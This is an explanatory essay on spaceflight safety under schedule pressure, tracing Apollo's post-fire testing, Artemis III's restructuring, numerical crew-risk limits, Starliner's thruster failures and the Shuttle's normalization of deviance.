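The review board advised NASA to keep Kennedy's goal of reaching the Moon by 1969 but to rank safety above schedule, and Congress agreed. Kennedy's speech had not said which should take priority if "safely" and "before this decade is out" conflicted.

The first crewed flight, due in early 1967, took place in October 1968. Simpkinson describes part of the engineers' work during the delay. They sent 79 questions to the suppliers of 33 assemblies, a cross section of the spacecraft's equipment, and learned that many acceptance tests were inadequate and some didn't exist. NASA then compared 20 other aerospace programs and rewrote its rules. Parts now had to withstand stronger shaking along three axes while testers watched for broken connections. Vibration tests changed significantly for 80 of about 150 items on the lunar module, which would carry two astronauts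 down to the Moon's surface, and for 80 of the 200 or more items on the command and service modules, which carried the crew to the Moon and back. Dozens of other parts got new tests at high and low temperatures.

By December 1969, engineers had run more than 15,000 of these tests. At first, more than a quarter of the units of some parts failed, and for a few parts more than half did. Simpkinson calculates from the failure rates that the program caught about 65 faults before each flight that could have threatened the crew or the mission. On the first six crewed flights, each vehicle still had about eight hardware failures, but none of them endangered the crew or stopped the mission. Simpkinson was a NASA engineer assessing NASA's own work, and his 65 is an estimate. Even if it is several times too high, the old tests let through an alarming number of faults.

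The schedule still mattered. Some equipment in the third and fourth lunar modules, which flew on Apollo 9 and Apollo 10, had not passed the new tests, and NASA couldn't remove it without serious disruption. When similar parts failed tests, Simpkinson writes, managers weighed the likelihood and consequences of a failure, then either installed newly tested equipment or accepted the risk.

The fire delayed Apollo by more than a year, but the program still met Kennedy's deadline with five months to spare, partly because of all-up testing. Just before the fire, NASA expected to land in late 1968, about a year ahead of the deadline, and the delay used up that year. The schedule that Mueller inherited put the landing in 1971, after the deadline, so it had no margin to absorb a delay. He had cut tests to meet the deadline, but doing so also created the margin that later gave NASA time for better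 tests.

Apollo was also lucky that part of the delay after the fire overlapped with one it would have had anyway. According to NASA's history, no lunar module capable of landing was ready until the summer of 1969 because of basic technical problems that extra staff couldn't have solved any faster.

### Five flights in nine months

Once crews were flying again, NASA moved very quickly, but it took the landing apart into steps.

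| Flight | Launch | Main new step with a crew aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | Command and service modules in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | Saturn V launch; flight to lunar orbit |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | Lunar module, flown and docked in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | Lunar module in lunar orbit, stopping short of a landing |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | Landing and liftoff from the Moon |

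Most of these flights added one large new step to what earlier crews had done. By the time Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin started down toward the surface, other crews had flown the rocket, the capsule, the lunar module and the route. Only the final descent, the time on the surface and the liftoff from the Moon were new.

Apollo could take small steps quickly because it built vehicles well before they were due to fly. When Apollo 7 splashed down, the Saturn V for Apollo 8 was already on the launch pad and the one for Apollo 9 was in the assembly building. Building ahead is very expensive, and it means building the next vehicle before anyone has learned from the last one's flight. Flights were two or three months apart, which was enough time to fix a faulty procedure but usually not enough to redesign a part.

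Apollo 8 shows how the deadline still added risk. NASA had intended to test the lunar module in Earth orbit at about that point, but the module was late, so it sent a crew around the Moon without one. When Apollo 13's oxygen tank burst sixteen months later, the crew survived by moving into their lunar module. A similar explosion on Apollo 8 would almost certainly have killed everyone aboard. Reordering the missions kept the program moving but removed a lifeboat, although few people at the time thought of the lunar module that way.

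### The stacking of firsts

Artemis has a dated goal, landing astronauts on the Moon, within NASA's open-ended plan to stay there and eventually go on to Mars. Until February 2026, NASA planned for Artemis III to make the program's first landing.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, thought the plan for Artemis III put too much into one flight. The panel advises NASA and Congress but can't refuse permission to launch, so it isn't an independent safety authority. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III*, from the news site SpacePolicyOnline, describes the panel's annual report for 2025, published on February 25, 2026. The panel objected to the mission's "stacking of firsts", which it thought raised the risk and used up margin. The mission would have been the first to use SpaceX's Starship as a lunar lander, and Starship would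 have had to refuel in orbit, which nobody had done with such a vehicle. The crew would have worn new spacesuits, landed near the Moon's south pole, taken off in the lander and docked it with their capsule, Orion, in lunar orbit.

If a mission has six steps, each with a 95 percent chance of working, all six will work about 74 percent of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chances. If engineers could test three of the steps beforehand and fix whatever failed, so that those three were certain to work, the main mission's chance of success would rise to about 86 percent. More importantly, they could run the tests where a crew could survive a failure.

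The panel also doubted the date. It judged that a landing version of Starship was "probably not achievable" in time for a mission within the next few years, and it questioned whether a vehicle six times as tall as it is wide could land safely on rough polar ground. NASA had hired SpaceX in 2021 with a landing planned for 2024, and the date then slipped a year at a time. ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans* notes that the panel had already raised concerns in its report for 2023 about the number of first-time activities.

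The slipping date may partly explain why nobody split the mission sooner. If the landing always seems to be two or three years away, there never seems to be time to build an extra test flight, and each new date puts pressure on people just as the old one did. Artemis thus had some of the drawbacks of a deadline even though its managers kept moving it. Kennedy's date stayed fixed, which helped Mueller see in 1963 that the plan didn't fit the schedule and had to change.

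### Splitting the mission

Two days after the panel published its report, NASA changed the plan. In *NASA Adds Mission to Artemis Lunar Program, Updates Architecture* (2026), the agency announced that Artemis III would fly in 2027 and stay in low Earth orbit, where Orion would dock with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. Artemis IV would make the landing in 2028. Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, said that every flight should move the program forward without taking "unnecessary risk given previous learnings." RocketSTEM's *NASA announces major changes to Artemis lunar mission plans* (2026) compared the new Artemis III to Apollo 9, which tested the lunar module in Earth orbit.

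The panel had advised NASA to re-examine the objectives of Artemis III and strike a better balance of risk, but its report may not have prompted the decision, despite the timing. In NASA's release on the report, administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency was "already on the path to implementing change" and that the report added urgency. He also said that competition with China required NASA to fly more often, a reason that had little to do with safety. In February 2026, the same plan happened to serve both speed and safety, so the decision can't show which NASA would choose if the two conflicted.

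Artemis III will carry a spacer in place of the rocket's upper stage, with the same size and mass but no engine. NASA has only one of the existing upper stages left, and Ars Technica's *NASA provides some details about Artemis III, but hard decisions remain* (2026) reports that the agency chose a low orbit to save that stage for the landing. This is almost the reverse of all-up testing, for which Mueller got rid of dummy stages to reduce the number of flights.

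The main changes look like this:

| New step | Plan before February 2026 | Plan in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Orion docks with a lander | Lunar orbit, on the landing mission | Earth orbit on Artemis III, then lunar orbit on Artemis IV |
| Spacesuits for the surface | First use on the landing mission | A simpler suit, tested first on the space station in 2027 |
| Landing and liftoff with a crew | Artemis III | Artemis IV, in 2028 |
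| Refueling Starship in orbit | Before the landing, with no crew | The same |
| New upper stage for the rocket | Artemis IV | Artemis V |

NASA has moved the docking and suit tests earlier, to places where a crew can get home quickly. The landing, the liftoff and the docking in lunar orbit still happen together on Artemis IV. Apollo flew a whole mission, Apollo 10, between its test in Earth orbit and its landing, and Artemis has no crewed equivalent. *NASA's Artemis III Lander Test Will be a "Dress Rehearsal"* (Williams, 2026) reports that NASA also plans uncrewed lander demonstrations at the Moon before astronauts land. If those go ahead in full, they could serve part of Apollo 10's purpose without putting a crew at risk.

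The new upper stage has also moved from the fourth mission to the fifth. The stage, the Centaur V, is a descendant of the one Webb defended in 1962. It has flown on another rocket, but its first flight on NASA's rocket will be on a mission meant to land people.

### What the auditors found

The fullest account of the changes is in *NASA: Assessments of Major Projects* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Officials told GAO that they wanted to launch the rocket more often and to reduce the risk of the first landing by keeping the rocket's design the same from flight to flight. To do this, NASA stopped work on an upgraded upper stage and a second launch tower, and in March 2026 it paused a planned space station in lunar orbit.

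GAO was concerned about management. The lander project's budget and schedule don't cover the new Artemis III, because they were based on SpaceX's lander going straight to a landing. SpaceX and Blue Origin work under fixed-price contracts, so if NASA asks for something different, costs can rise and dates can slip. NASA needs an Orion capsule for Artemis V two years earlier than it had planned. It also wants to launch every year after Artemis III, although nearly three and a half years passed between Artemis I and Artemis II. One change can also require others. For example, the new upper stage means altering both the launch tower and Orion's connections to the rocket.

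Some of the old problems remain. At the time of GAO's review, the lander project was more than a year late on its two key demonstrations, a propellant transfer and an uncrewed mission. As of May 2026, SpaceX had still not shown that it could store and transfer propellant in orbit. GAO had warned NASA for years against approving aggressive schedules, thin reserves and immature technology together, because each makes the others worse.

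NASA also has fewer people to do this work. It lost more than 4,000 civil servants in 2025, about 22 percent of the total, and 25 of its 36 major projects reported some effect. The rocket program lost almost a fifth of its civilian staff. NASA has started hiring again, but the president's budget request for 2027 proposed another large cut. Splitting a mission adds a flight, which requires money and experienced people. In terms of the iron triangle, NASA has asked for more testing by nearly the same date without a dependable promise of more resources.

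### Pressure in 2026

Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, and the next mission soon came under pressure. In late spring, one of Blue Origin's New Glenn rockets, which the company uses for its landers, exploded. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin's moon landers* (2026), NASA then looked for a different rocket for the first of the landers to keep its dates. Changing rockets may be sensible, but it gives engineers new connections and loads to check, and schedule pressure tends to leave less time for that kind of work.

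In September, Isaacman emailed all of NASA's staff (reprinted in Cowing, 2026, *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA*). He wrote that he and his deputies were "putting pressure on the suppliers" to get parts back on schedule, and that NASA was building some components itself and helping Blue Origin repair its launch pad. *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026), a Mashable article, highlighted the delay the email described. Artemis III was about three months behind, and a summer 2027 launch was the "best-case scenario."

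In February, NASA was willing to dock with whichever lander was ready. By October 23, when Isaacman gave an update at Kennedy Space Center, it intended to fly both. ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo's urgency to build a moon base* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a two-week mission with three launches in quick succession. Orion would dock with Blue Origin's lander about 270 miles up, and then with Starship in a slightly lower orbit. NASA will choose between the two for the Artemis IV landing as late as it can. Flying both improves safety because NASA can compare the landers fairly and has a spare, but it also requires two companies and three rockets to be ready in the same few weeks.

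In his speech on 23 October 2026, Isaacman called for NASA to match Apollo's pace (Cowing, 2026, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*). He called the nine months from Apollo 7 to Apollo 11 a "playbook" that NASA already knew, and said the agency would no longer fool itself that "more time, more money, and flying less somehow make our work safer."

He has a point about infrequent flights. A team that launches every three and a half years loses people and practice between flights, and engineers get little evidence about the faults of a rocket that rarely flies. Standardizing the rocket and flying it more often is a reasonable response.

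Apollo's history weakens Isaacman's argument about time, though. NASA launched no crew for 21 months after the fire, and during that gap engineers found out how poor their acceptance tests were. The nine fast months came afterward, with redesigned hardware, retested parts and a production line that was already full. A manager who copies that pace without allowing time for similar testing is copying only the easier part of Apollo's schedule. Time alone didn't make Apollo safer, but the engineers needed it to retest the spacecraft. Apollo also had a great deal of money, as Isaacman acknowledged when he spoke of the "extraordinary national resources" behind it.

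### Merging steps and splitting them

Mueller's all-up testing put many new things into one flight to keep a date, while the Artemis redesign took new things out of one flight after the safety panel had called it a high risk. Both decisions can be right, because Mueller combined his steps on uncrewed rockets, where a failure would have meant lost hardware and months of delay. The original Artemis III plan combined them on a mission that would have left a crew on the Moon, depending on a lander that had never launched a crew from the surface.

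It seems, then, that a program with a tight deadline should combine first-time tests while flights are uncrewed and spread them across separate flights once people are aboard. Apollo roughly did this, except on Apollo 8, and it had enough hardware in production to add flights without missing its deadline. Artemis has so far spread out the crewed steps, but the uncrewed tests that should come first, refueling in orbit and landing on the Moon, are behind schedule.

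A fixed date matters most when managers decide how to respond to those late tests. If refueling slips into 2028, NASA can delay the landing too, choose Blue Origin's lander, or accept a less thorough demonstration than it had planned. The last option would be the least noticeable, since the landing would keep its name and year. NASA is less likely to take it than it was a year ago because it has two companies to choose from, has said it will choose based on the tests, and has not yet published a firm launch date for Artemis III, which leaves it some room to wait.

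The plan was still in place at the start of December 2026. EconoTimes' *Artemis III Crew Inspects Orion Ahead of 2027 Orbital Tests* (2026) reported on December 4 that the crew had inspected their capsule in mid-November, with a 14-day flight in Earth orbit due in 2027 and a landing in 2028. NASA planned to test the rocket around the end of the year by filling it with propellant on the ground. If NASA finds a leak, as it has on earlier Artemis rockets, the repair will take time from a schedule that was already three months behind in September.

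## Safety written into the goal

It is much easier to tell whether a program has missed its deadline than whether it is safe enough. Kennedy set NASA's safety standard with one word, "safely", but he also made the crew's return part of the goal. A program told only to land a man on the Moon could have sent one before it knew how to bring him home.

A safety clause binds when people would choose differently without it, as when it stops managers from launching or makes them carry a spare valve they would rather leave off to save weight. For a clause to have this effect, engineers have to turn it into requirements they can apply to individual parts. Someone names the harm, such as the death of a crew member, and either limits how often it may happen or writes a rule that every design must obey. Engineers divide the limit among the vehicle's parts, design each part to meet its share, and show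 that it does. Someone also has to decide what happens when a part falls short.

### Apollo's two numbers

NASA, not Kennedy or Congress, chose Apollo's numerical targets. Each mission was to have a 0.99 probability of success and a 0.999 probability of returning its crew alive. Under these targets, one mission in a hundred could fail, but the crew had to survive nine out of ten failures.

If a spacecraft has 100 systems that could each kill the crew by failing, a 0.999 chance of crew survival requires that each fail fatally no more than about once in 100,000 missions. Levine, who was in charge of the Apollo spacecraft's reliability at NASA's center in Houston, lists dividing the target this way as one of the contractors' standard tasks in *Apollo Spacecraft Reliability Program Control*.

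By the usual account, an early calculation put the odds of landing a crew and returning it so low that NASA's managers lost faith in such estimates and worried about how the public would react to them. NASA may have been partly hiding bad news, but the calculation was also poor evidence because engineers had little data on the failure rates of parts that had never flown.

### How many flights it takes to prove a number

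Flying the vehicle would not have settled the question either. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk of losing a crew on each flight is below p, a program needs enough consecutive safe flights, n, that a vehicle with risk p would have had at most a 5 percent chance of completing them all. That means (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small risks.

| Risk to rule out, per flight | Flights needed with no loss | Flights needed if one crew is lost | Flights with no loss for only 50% confidence |
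|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 69 |
| 1 in 270 | 808 | about 1,280 | 187 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 693 |

Apollo's eleven safe crewed flights show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the risk per flight was below about 24 percent. The middle row is the limit NASA later set for commercial capsules. SpaceX's capsule made twelve crew rotation launches to the space station between late 2020 and early 2026. At that pace, 808 flights would take about 350 years.

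The arithmetic also assumes that every flight uses the same vehicle. Guarro (2014), in *Quantitative Launch and Space Transport Vehicle Reliability and Safety Requirements*, points out that this is rarely true. The Titan IV rocket flew 39 times, but in two main versions and with three upper-stage arrangements, so the record for any one configuration is much shorter. Programs are right to fix each fault they find, but each fix also changes the vehicle whose safety they are trying to prove.

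### Rules in place of numbers

Instead of proving a number, NASA relied on a design policy, which Levine quotes as "no single failure shall mean loss of crew". Under a companion rule, no single failure should force a crew to abandon the mission. Engineers worked through the spacecraft part by part, asking how each could fail and what would follow. Every dangerous failure needed a specific response, such as a redesign, a test or a tighter quality check. The contractors still made numerical predictions, but Levine wanted NASA to depend less on them.

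An engineer can check a rule like this on a drawing, years before anyone flies. Levine also describes a policy of not launching spacecraft with unresolved failures. About 500 people worked on reliability at NASA and its main contractors, and they typically made up 3 to 5 percent of a contractor's engineers. They were meant to act as a check on the designers, but Levine, borrowing from the management writer Chester Barnard, ended by telling them that their responsibilities would be much greater than their authority.

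The rule that a spacecraft must tolerate any single failure has gaps. Some parts can't have a spare, such as the single engine that lifted astronauts off the Moon. One failure can also cause another, as when one of Apollo 13's oxygen tanks burst and the crew lost the oxygen in the other tank too. Later programs have had the same trouble. Orion must tolerate any single failure except in two categories of hardware, one of which is parts designed to "minimum risk" because they can't have a backup (Green, Havenhill and colleagues, 2019, in *Trends in Human Spaceflight*). Technical authorities and a safety review panel must agree to exceptions.

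NASA needed more than a design rule, because a sound vehicle can still fly a dangerous mission. Rice (1975), in *Apollo Experience Report*, describes how the Houston center strengthened its flight safety office after the 1967 fire. The office had been small and advisory, and it lost sight of much of the work as Apollo grew. After the fire, it absorbed most of the center's other safety groups, reported directly to the center's director and gained experienced contract engineers. Its staff sat in on design reviews and test planning, and Rice credits an atmosphere in which people felt free to raise problems.

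The office wrote a risk assessment for each mission. The staff tracked each identified hazard until engineers removed it or both the safety office and the program office accepted it in writing. Before the first Apollo spacewalk, on Apollo 9, the staff listed ten hazards of the most serious kind, including a tear in the suit and the astronaut drifting away from the spacecraft. They analyzed each one, judged it improbable and recorded why, and none of the ten happened.

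Rice was assessing his own agency, and one safe spacewalk is weak evidence that the ten judgments were right. But the procedure made people write down their reasons before a flight, so that others could challenge them. It couldn't help with hazards that nobody had thought of. Rice claims that NASA had identified the dangers adequately, except for the fire and perhaps Apollo 13.

### The limit of 1 in 270

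NASA returned to numerical limits on risk when it stopped designing the vehicles itself. Its Commercial Crew Program pays Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station in capsules the companies develop. Their contracts limit the risk of losing a crew to 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment*, and launch and re-entry each have a limit of 1 in 500. NASA set the two limits separately so that a company couldn't use a very safe launch to make up for weak protection during re-entry, as a 2011 interview in Boing Boing explains.

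The overall limit of 1 in 270 is stricter than the separate limits for launch and re-entry combined. A capsule that only just met both 1-in-500 limits would have a combined risk of 1 in 250 and would fail. If launch and re-entry each carried a risk of 1 in 1,000, the seven months in orbit could add only about 1 in 590. Even so, the overall limit allows more than twice the risk of the benchmark NASA first proposed after the Shuttle, according to Fox Business' *NASA's Latest Capsules Expected to Pose Greater Risks Transporting Astronauts*.

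Engineers can't fly 800 test missions to check the limit, so they use a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of events that could kill a crew and break each one into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve followed by a backup that doesn't open. They assign each failure a probability from handbooks, ground tests or earlier flights, combine the probabilities within each sequence and add the results. If a valve sticks once in 1,000 missions and its backup independently fails once in 100, that sequence contributes 1 in 100,000.

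The largest share of the capsules' estimated risk came from tiny meteoroids and orbital debris, which can damage a heat shield that has to survive re-entry months later. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* quotes a warning that the results "depend very heavily on the model of orbital debris". A better debris model can therefore move a capsule from failing to passing with no change to the capsule itself. GAO said in 2018 that the result could also depend on who within NASA did the analysis, and recommended that the agency clarify how it would decide what risk to tolerate.

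NASA's safety panel doubted that either company would meet the limit. In August 2019, however, NASA documented that Boeing had met it, and in March 2020 that SpaceX had too, according to GAO. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, had not yet been to space in August 2019.

### What the calculation leaves out

A risk assessment can add up only the accident sequences that analysts include. Guarro found that rocket makers usually estimate reliability from the random failure rates of parts and leave out mistakes in design, manufacture and preparation. But in the American launch records he studied, from 1957 to early 2011, no failure was known to result from a random part failure. Design, workmanship and process errors caused most of the failures.

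The Titan IV's designers had predicted that the rocket, excluding its upper stage, would fail about once in 400 flights. It failed twice in 39. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures would have been about 1 in 230, so bad luck is a poor explanation. NASA's assessments for crewed vehicles cover more than Guarro's handbook method, including debris and some human error, but they can't include a design mistake that nobody has noticed.

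Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, tried to measure how much such analyses miss. Using a risk model that NASA built after both Shuttle accidents, they estimated how dangerous earlier flights had been. By that model, the first Shuttle flight had about a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew. Just before the 25th flight, the risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. Similarly, nuclear reactors around the world had melted down about once in 5,000 reactor-years of operation, four times as often as an American study had predicted in 1975.

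The three then suggested how much hidden risk to allow for, depending on how a program is run. The last two columns show NASA's limit of 1 in 270 with their multipliers applied.

| Program | Total risk as a multiple of calculated risk | Calculated risk needed to keep total risk at 1 in 270 | Total risk if the analysis gives exactly 1 in 270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same system, with risk no longer falling | 1 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 270 |
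| New system, mild time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, familiar technology | 2 | 1 in 540 | 1 in 135 |
| New system, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, new technology | 5 | 1 in 1,350 | 1 in 54 |
| New system, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, technology far beyond experience | up to 10 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 27 |

If these multipliers are even roughly right, the deadline in a program's specification affects how far its safety analysis should be trusted. If two programs had the same calculated risk, the one in a hurry would probably be more dangerous. The evidence is thin, though. The second row rests mainly on the Delta rocket and the last on the Soviet Soyuz family. Time pressure, new technology and rigid management also tended to occur together, so the hidden risk due to time pressure alone can't be separated out.

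### Whether to set a number at all

The best argument for a numerical limit is that it shows engineers where the danger is. A rule about single failures doesn't help much with debris, because a spacecraft can't carry a spare heat shield. Once risk estimates showed that debris dominated the risk, NASA worked to improve its models with experiments mounted on the station and on cargo capsules, as SpaceNews reported. A numerical limit also lets a government hold two companies to the same standard while each chooses its own design. Guarro, a critic of such requirements, agrees that risk models are useful for finding a vehicle's weakest parts.

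He objects to using them as a test that a vendor must pass. The methods that leave out the most common causes of failure give the most favorable results, while realistic ones give worse results with wide uncertainty, which he calls "often not politically palatable". A contractor facing a limit, and an agency that wants the contractor to succeed, therefore both have a reason to prefer the favorable method. Analysts acting in good faith can also reach very different estimates. Benjamin and colleagues list a 1982 estimate for the Shuttle of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and one from 1983 of about 1 in 35. After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found a similar gap between the estimates of NASA's managers and those of its engineers.

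These objections are weaker when a numerical risk limit comes with a margin. NASA routinely holds back reserves of money, time and weight, but Benjamin and colleagues found that its safety policies required no equivalent for calculated risk. In its report for 2014, the safety panel had asked for "a healthy margin" between calculated risk and the limit. Such a margin keeps a crew's risk within the limit even if the analysis is moderately wrong.

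### Starliner's crew test

NASA had several warnings about Starliner before it carried anyone. Tests before its first uncrewed flight, in 2019, showed that its thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for, and thrusters failed on both that flight and the second, in 2022. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed test without resolving the heating problem, according to *We failed them*, The Space Review's account of the later investigation.

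Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on the Starliner capsule on June 5, 2024, for a mission of eight to 14 days. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four, and Starliner docked. NASA spent the summer deciding how to bring the crew home and, in September, landed the capsule empty. During the descent, a thruster in the crew module failed. If its one remaining backup had also failed, anyone aboard would have died. Wilmore and Williams came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

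The failure-tolerance standard also applied to those thrusters, but it had been waived. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says it was unclear how NASA and Boeing had made that decision, apparently without the flight or test data to justify it. The panel worried that when roles are unclear, decisions about risk can pass to contractors, whose interests may differ from NASA's.

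The panel nevertheless praised the decision to land the capsule empty, and wrote that NASA had demanded proof that a crewed return was safe instead of making dissenters prove that it wasn't. But some of the 66 people interviewed by the investigators who reported later felt that they had been expected to show that Starliner was unsafe. Interviewees described yelling in meetings, and one compared disagreeing to "pushing a rock uphill". The panel had watched the formal process, while the investigators also talked to line engineers, who are better placed to know how hard it was to object. Both accounts could be right if NASA reached a sound decision through a bad process.

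On February 19, 2026, more than 20 months after the launch, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The label doesn't show how close the crew came to dying, because it covers any accident that does more than $2 million in damage and any unexpected loss of controlled flight. The category includes the Challenger and Columbia accidents, but also a NASA research plane's recent wheels-up landing, which hurt nobody.

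The delay in classifying Starliner's 2024 crewed flight mattered more than the classification itself. The safety panel found that, without a declared mishap or close call, NASA and Boeing staff were confused about who owned the risk and who could make decisions. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, thought an early declaration would have "dramatically improved" how people worked through the question of the crew's return. The panel's report for 2025, quoted by SpaceQ, called the failure to declare a mishap or close call "a diffusion of safety accountability". Yet NASA had designated Starliner's uncrewed 2019 flight a high-visibility close call. ClickOrlando (2026) reported that Isaacman blamed the lack of a declaration in 2024 on internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program and flights on track.

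That pressure came partly from the program's goal. NASA wanted two companies able to carry crews, so that trouble with one wouldn't ground its astronauts. The investigators named this goal as a root cause of the greater risk NASA accepted. The other root causes were NASA's hands-off approach to the early contracts and weak systems engineering at Boeing. Some witnesses believed the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Launch dates added to the pressure, as they have in Artemis. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed test, Starliner was within six months of a planned launch.

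### When a safety clause has force

The goal of having two providers also made the safe decision possible. By the time NASA had to choose, the crew had already completed the parts of the test that needed them aboard, and another company's capsule could bring them home. The safety panel stressed both facts. Refusing to use Starliner was expensive and embarrassing for NASA, but it didn't strand the astronauts or cancel the station's work. Apollo's crews had no second vehicle, so Apollo's managers had to enforce "safely" before launch, when refusing meant only a delay. A safety clause is most likely to be followed if the program still has an acceptable alternative when someone objects.

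A safety goal also needs a test that a design can fail. Starliner met the 1-in-270 limit by analysis in 2019, and three flights with thruster problems followed. The failure-tolerance rule was a better test, because engineers could see from the design that the crew module's thrusters didn't meet it. But the people who wanted the flight could obtain a waiver, so the rule recorded the risk without preventing it. Such a limit should include a margin for what the analysis misses, and anyone who wants an exception should have to bring test data to an independent safety authority. Apollo's written hazard lists partly served this purpose, although the program office shared in accepting the risks.

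The panel has recommended that NASA's rules unambiguously require a prompt declaration after any event that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft. NASA published the recommendation in February 2026, along with Isaacman's promise of more openness. The change is modest, but managers would no longer have to decide, in the middle of a crisis, whether to start an investigation that might hurt their own program.

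Starliner's next flights will soon show how much has changed. An uncrewed cargo flight is due in late December 2026 or January 2027, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, NASA Eye Starliner Uncrewed Return To Flight In December* (2026). Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) reports that NASA won't put astronauts on the capsule before 2028, and Wall's *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028* (2026) adds that the agency doesn't know when it will certify it. If the thrusters malfunction again, NASA will have to choose between delaying again and accepting the risk again. The space station is due to retire around 2030, and few missions are left for a second provider.

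## Programs with no end state: the Space Shuttle, weapons plants and naval reactors

Unlike Apollo's managers, the people who run an open-ended capability program can't say when they will be finished, so they need another way to show Congress that the money is well spent. They usually rely on a proxy measure, a countable quantity that stands in for the real aim, such as flights per year or tons of plutonium. The multitask model predicts that effort will drift toward whatever people count, and the Space Shuttle and the American nuclear weapons plants both support that prediction. The Navy's nuclear submarine programs also had no end state, yet their safety record is strong, so an open-ended goal can't be enough to cause the drift.

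### What NASA promised for the Shuttle

NASA first imagined the Shuttle as a reusable ferry to carry crews and supplies to orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident* (2003), the first part of the official report on the loss of the Shuttle Columbia, describes what the agency hoped the ferry would support after Apollo: a 12-person space station by 1975, much bigger stations later, and trips to Mars. President Nixon rejected nearly all of this. NASA still had its plan for the ferry, but it had no stations to serve, and the White House budget office doubted the value of human spaceflight.

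NASA argued that the Shuttle would save money. If one reusable vehicle launched every American scientific, commercial and military satellite, the cost of each launch would fall sharply. Those payloads added up to 50 flights a year, enough to justify the investment on paper.

The calculation held only if the Department of Defense was a customer, and the department wanted a 60-foot cargo bay, a capacity of 40,000 pounds, and the ability to land back at a West Coast launch site after a single orbit over the poles. The Earth turns beneath a spacecraft during that orbit, so the Shuttle would have to maneuver 1,100 miles east on its way down, which required large delta-shaped wings and a tougher heat shield. The budget office capped the cost of development. To stay under the cap, NASA gave up on a fully reusable vehicle and chose solid-fuel boosters, which were cheaper to develop but more expensive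 to operate than liquid-fuel ones. No piloted spacecraft had used solid-fuel boosters before. NASA also left out a crew escape system because it believed the Shuttle would be far safer than earlier spacecraft.

A failed booster joint destroyed Challenger, and a hole in the heat shield on one wing destroyed Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that a vehicle meant to be "all things to all people" was inherently riskier than one with more realistic goals. The two accidents don't prove that another design would have been safer, since any reusable spacecraft needs a lot of thrust and a heat shield.

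NASA never flew the Shuttle to orbit without a crew. It tested the main parts separately on the ground and relied on analytical models to certify the whole vehicle. On July 4, 1982, after only four flights, President Reagan declared the Shuttle "fully operational". NASA wanted that label because it hoped for quick approval of a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle still counted as experimental, and because it was competing for satellite launches with Ariane, a European rocket. NASA charged commercial customers $42 million a launch, less than a third of what a launch cost.

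| | Projected in the 1970s | Achieved by the end of 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per year | 50 | 9, the most in any year so far |
| Time to prepare a returned Shuttle | 10 working days | 67 days on average |
| Cost per flight, in 1971 dollars | $7.7 million | About $53 million |

By then, NASA had cut its goal to 24 flights a year by 1989. At the 1985 pace of 67 days of preparation per flight, four Shuttles could make only about 22 flights a year, even if they spent no time in space. Managers could meet the goal only by getting the same work done faster. According to the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, the rising flight rate had already compressed training, caused a shortage of spare parts and focused resources on near-term problems.

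### Eroded seals

Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each Shuttle booster against the burning gas inside. If the first ring failed, the second was supposed to hold. The rings were not supposed to erode, but after some flights engineers found that hot gas had damaged them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) reconstructs how people at NASA came to accept damaged O-rings. The first damaged ring violated the design. Engineers analyzed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage, and recommended flying. They then took the next damaged ring as confirmation of their analysis instead of a second violation. When a ring came back in worse condition and the crew had landed safely, engineers extended the range of damage they considered normal. Several flights with no damage usually followed each bad one, so the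 warnings seemed weak. Managers also reviewed the incidents one at a time, and each decision to fly looked reasonable by itself.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the "normalization of deviance". As Jones summarizes her argument, difficult goals and limited resources had turned Apollo's safety culture into a "culture of production" that emphasized efficiency and following rules over solving problems. She had expected to find misconduct. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her explaining that she picked the three most controversial rule violations for close study and discovered that all of them were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". One example was NASA's formal process for granting waivers. For anyone designing a safety requirement, this suggests that people can gradually weaken a limit without breaking any rules, as long as the rules let them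 approve their own exceptions.

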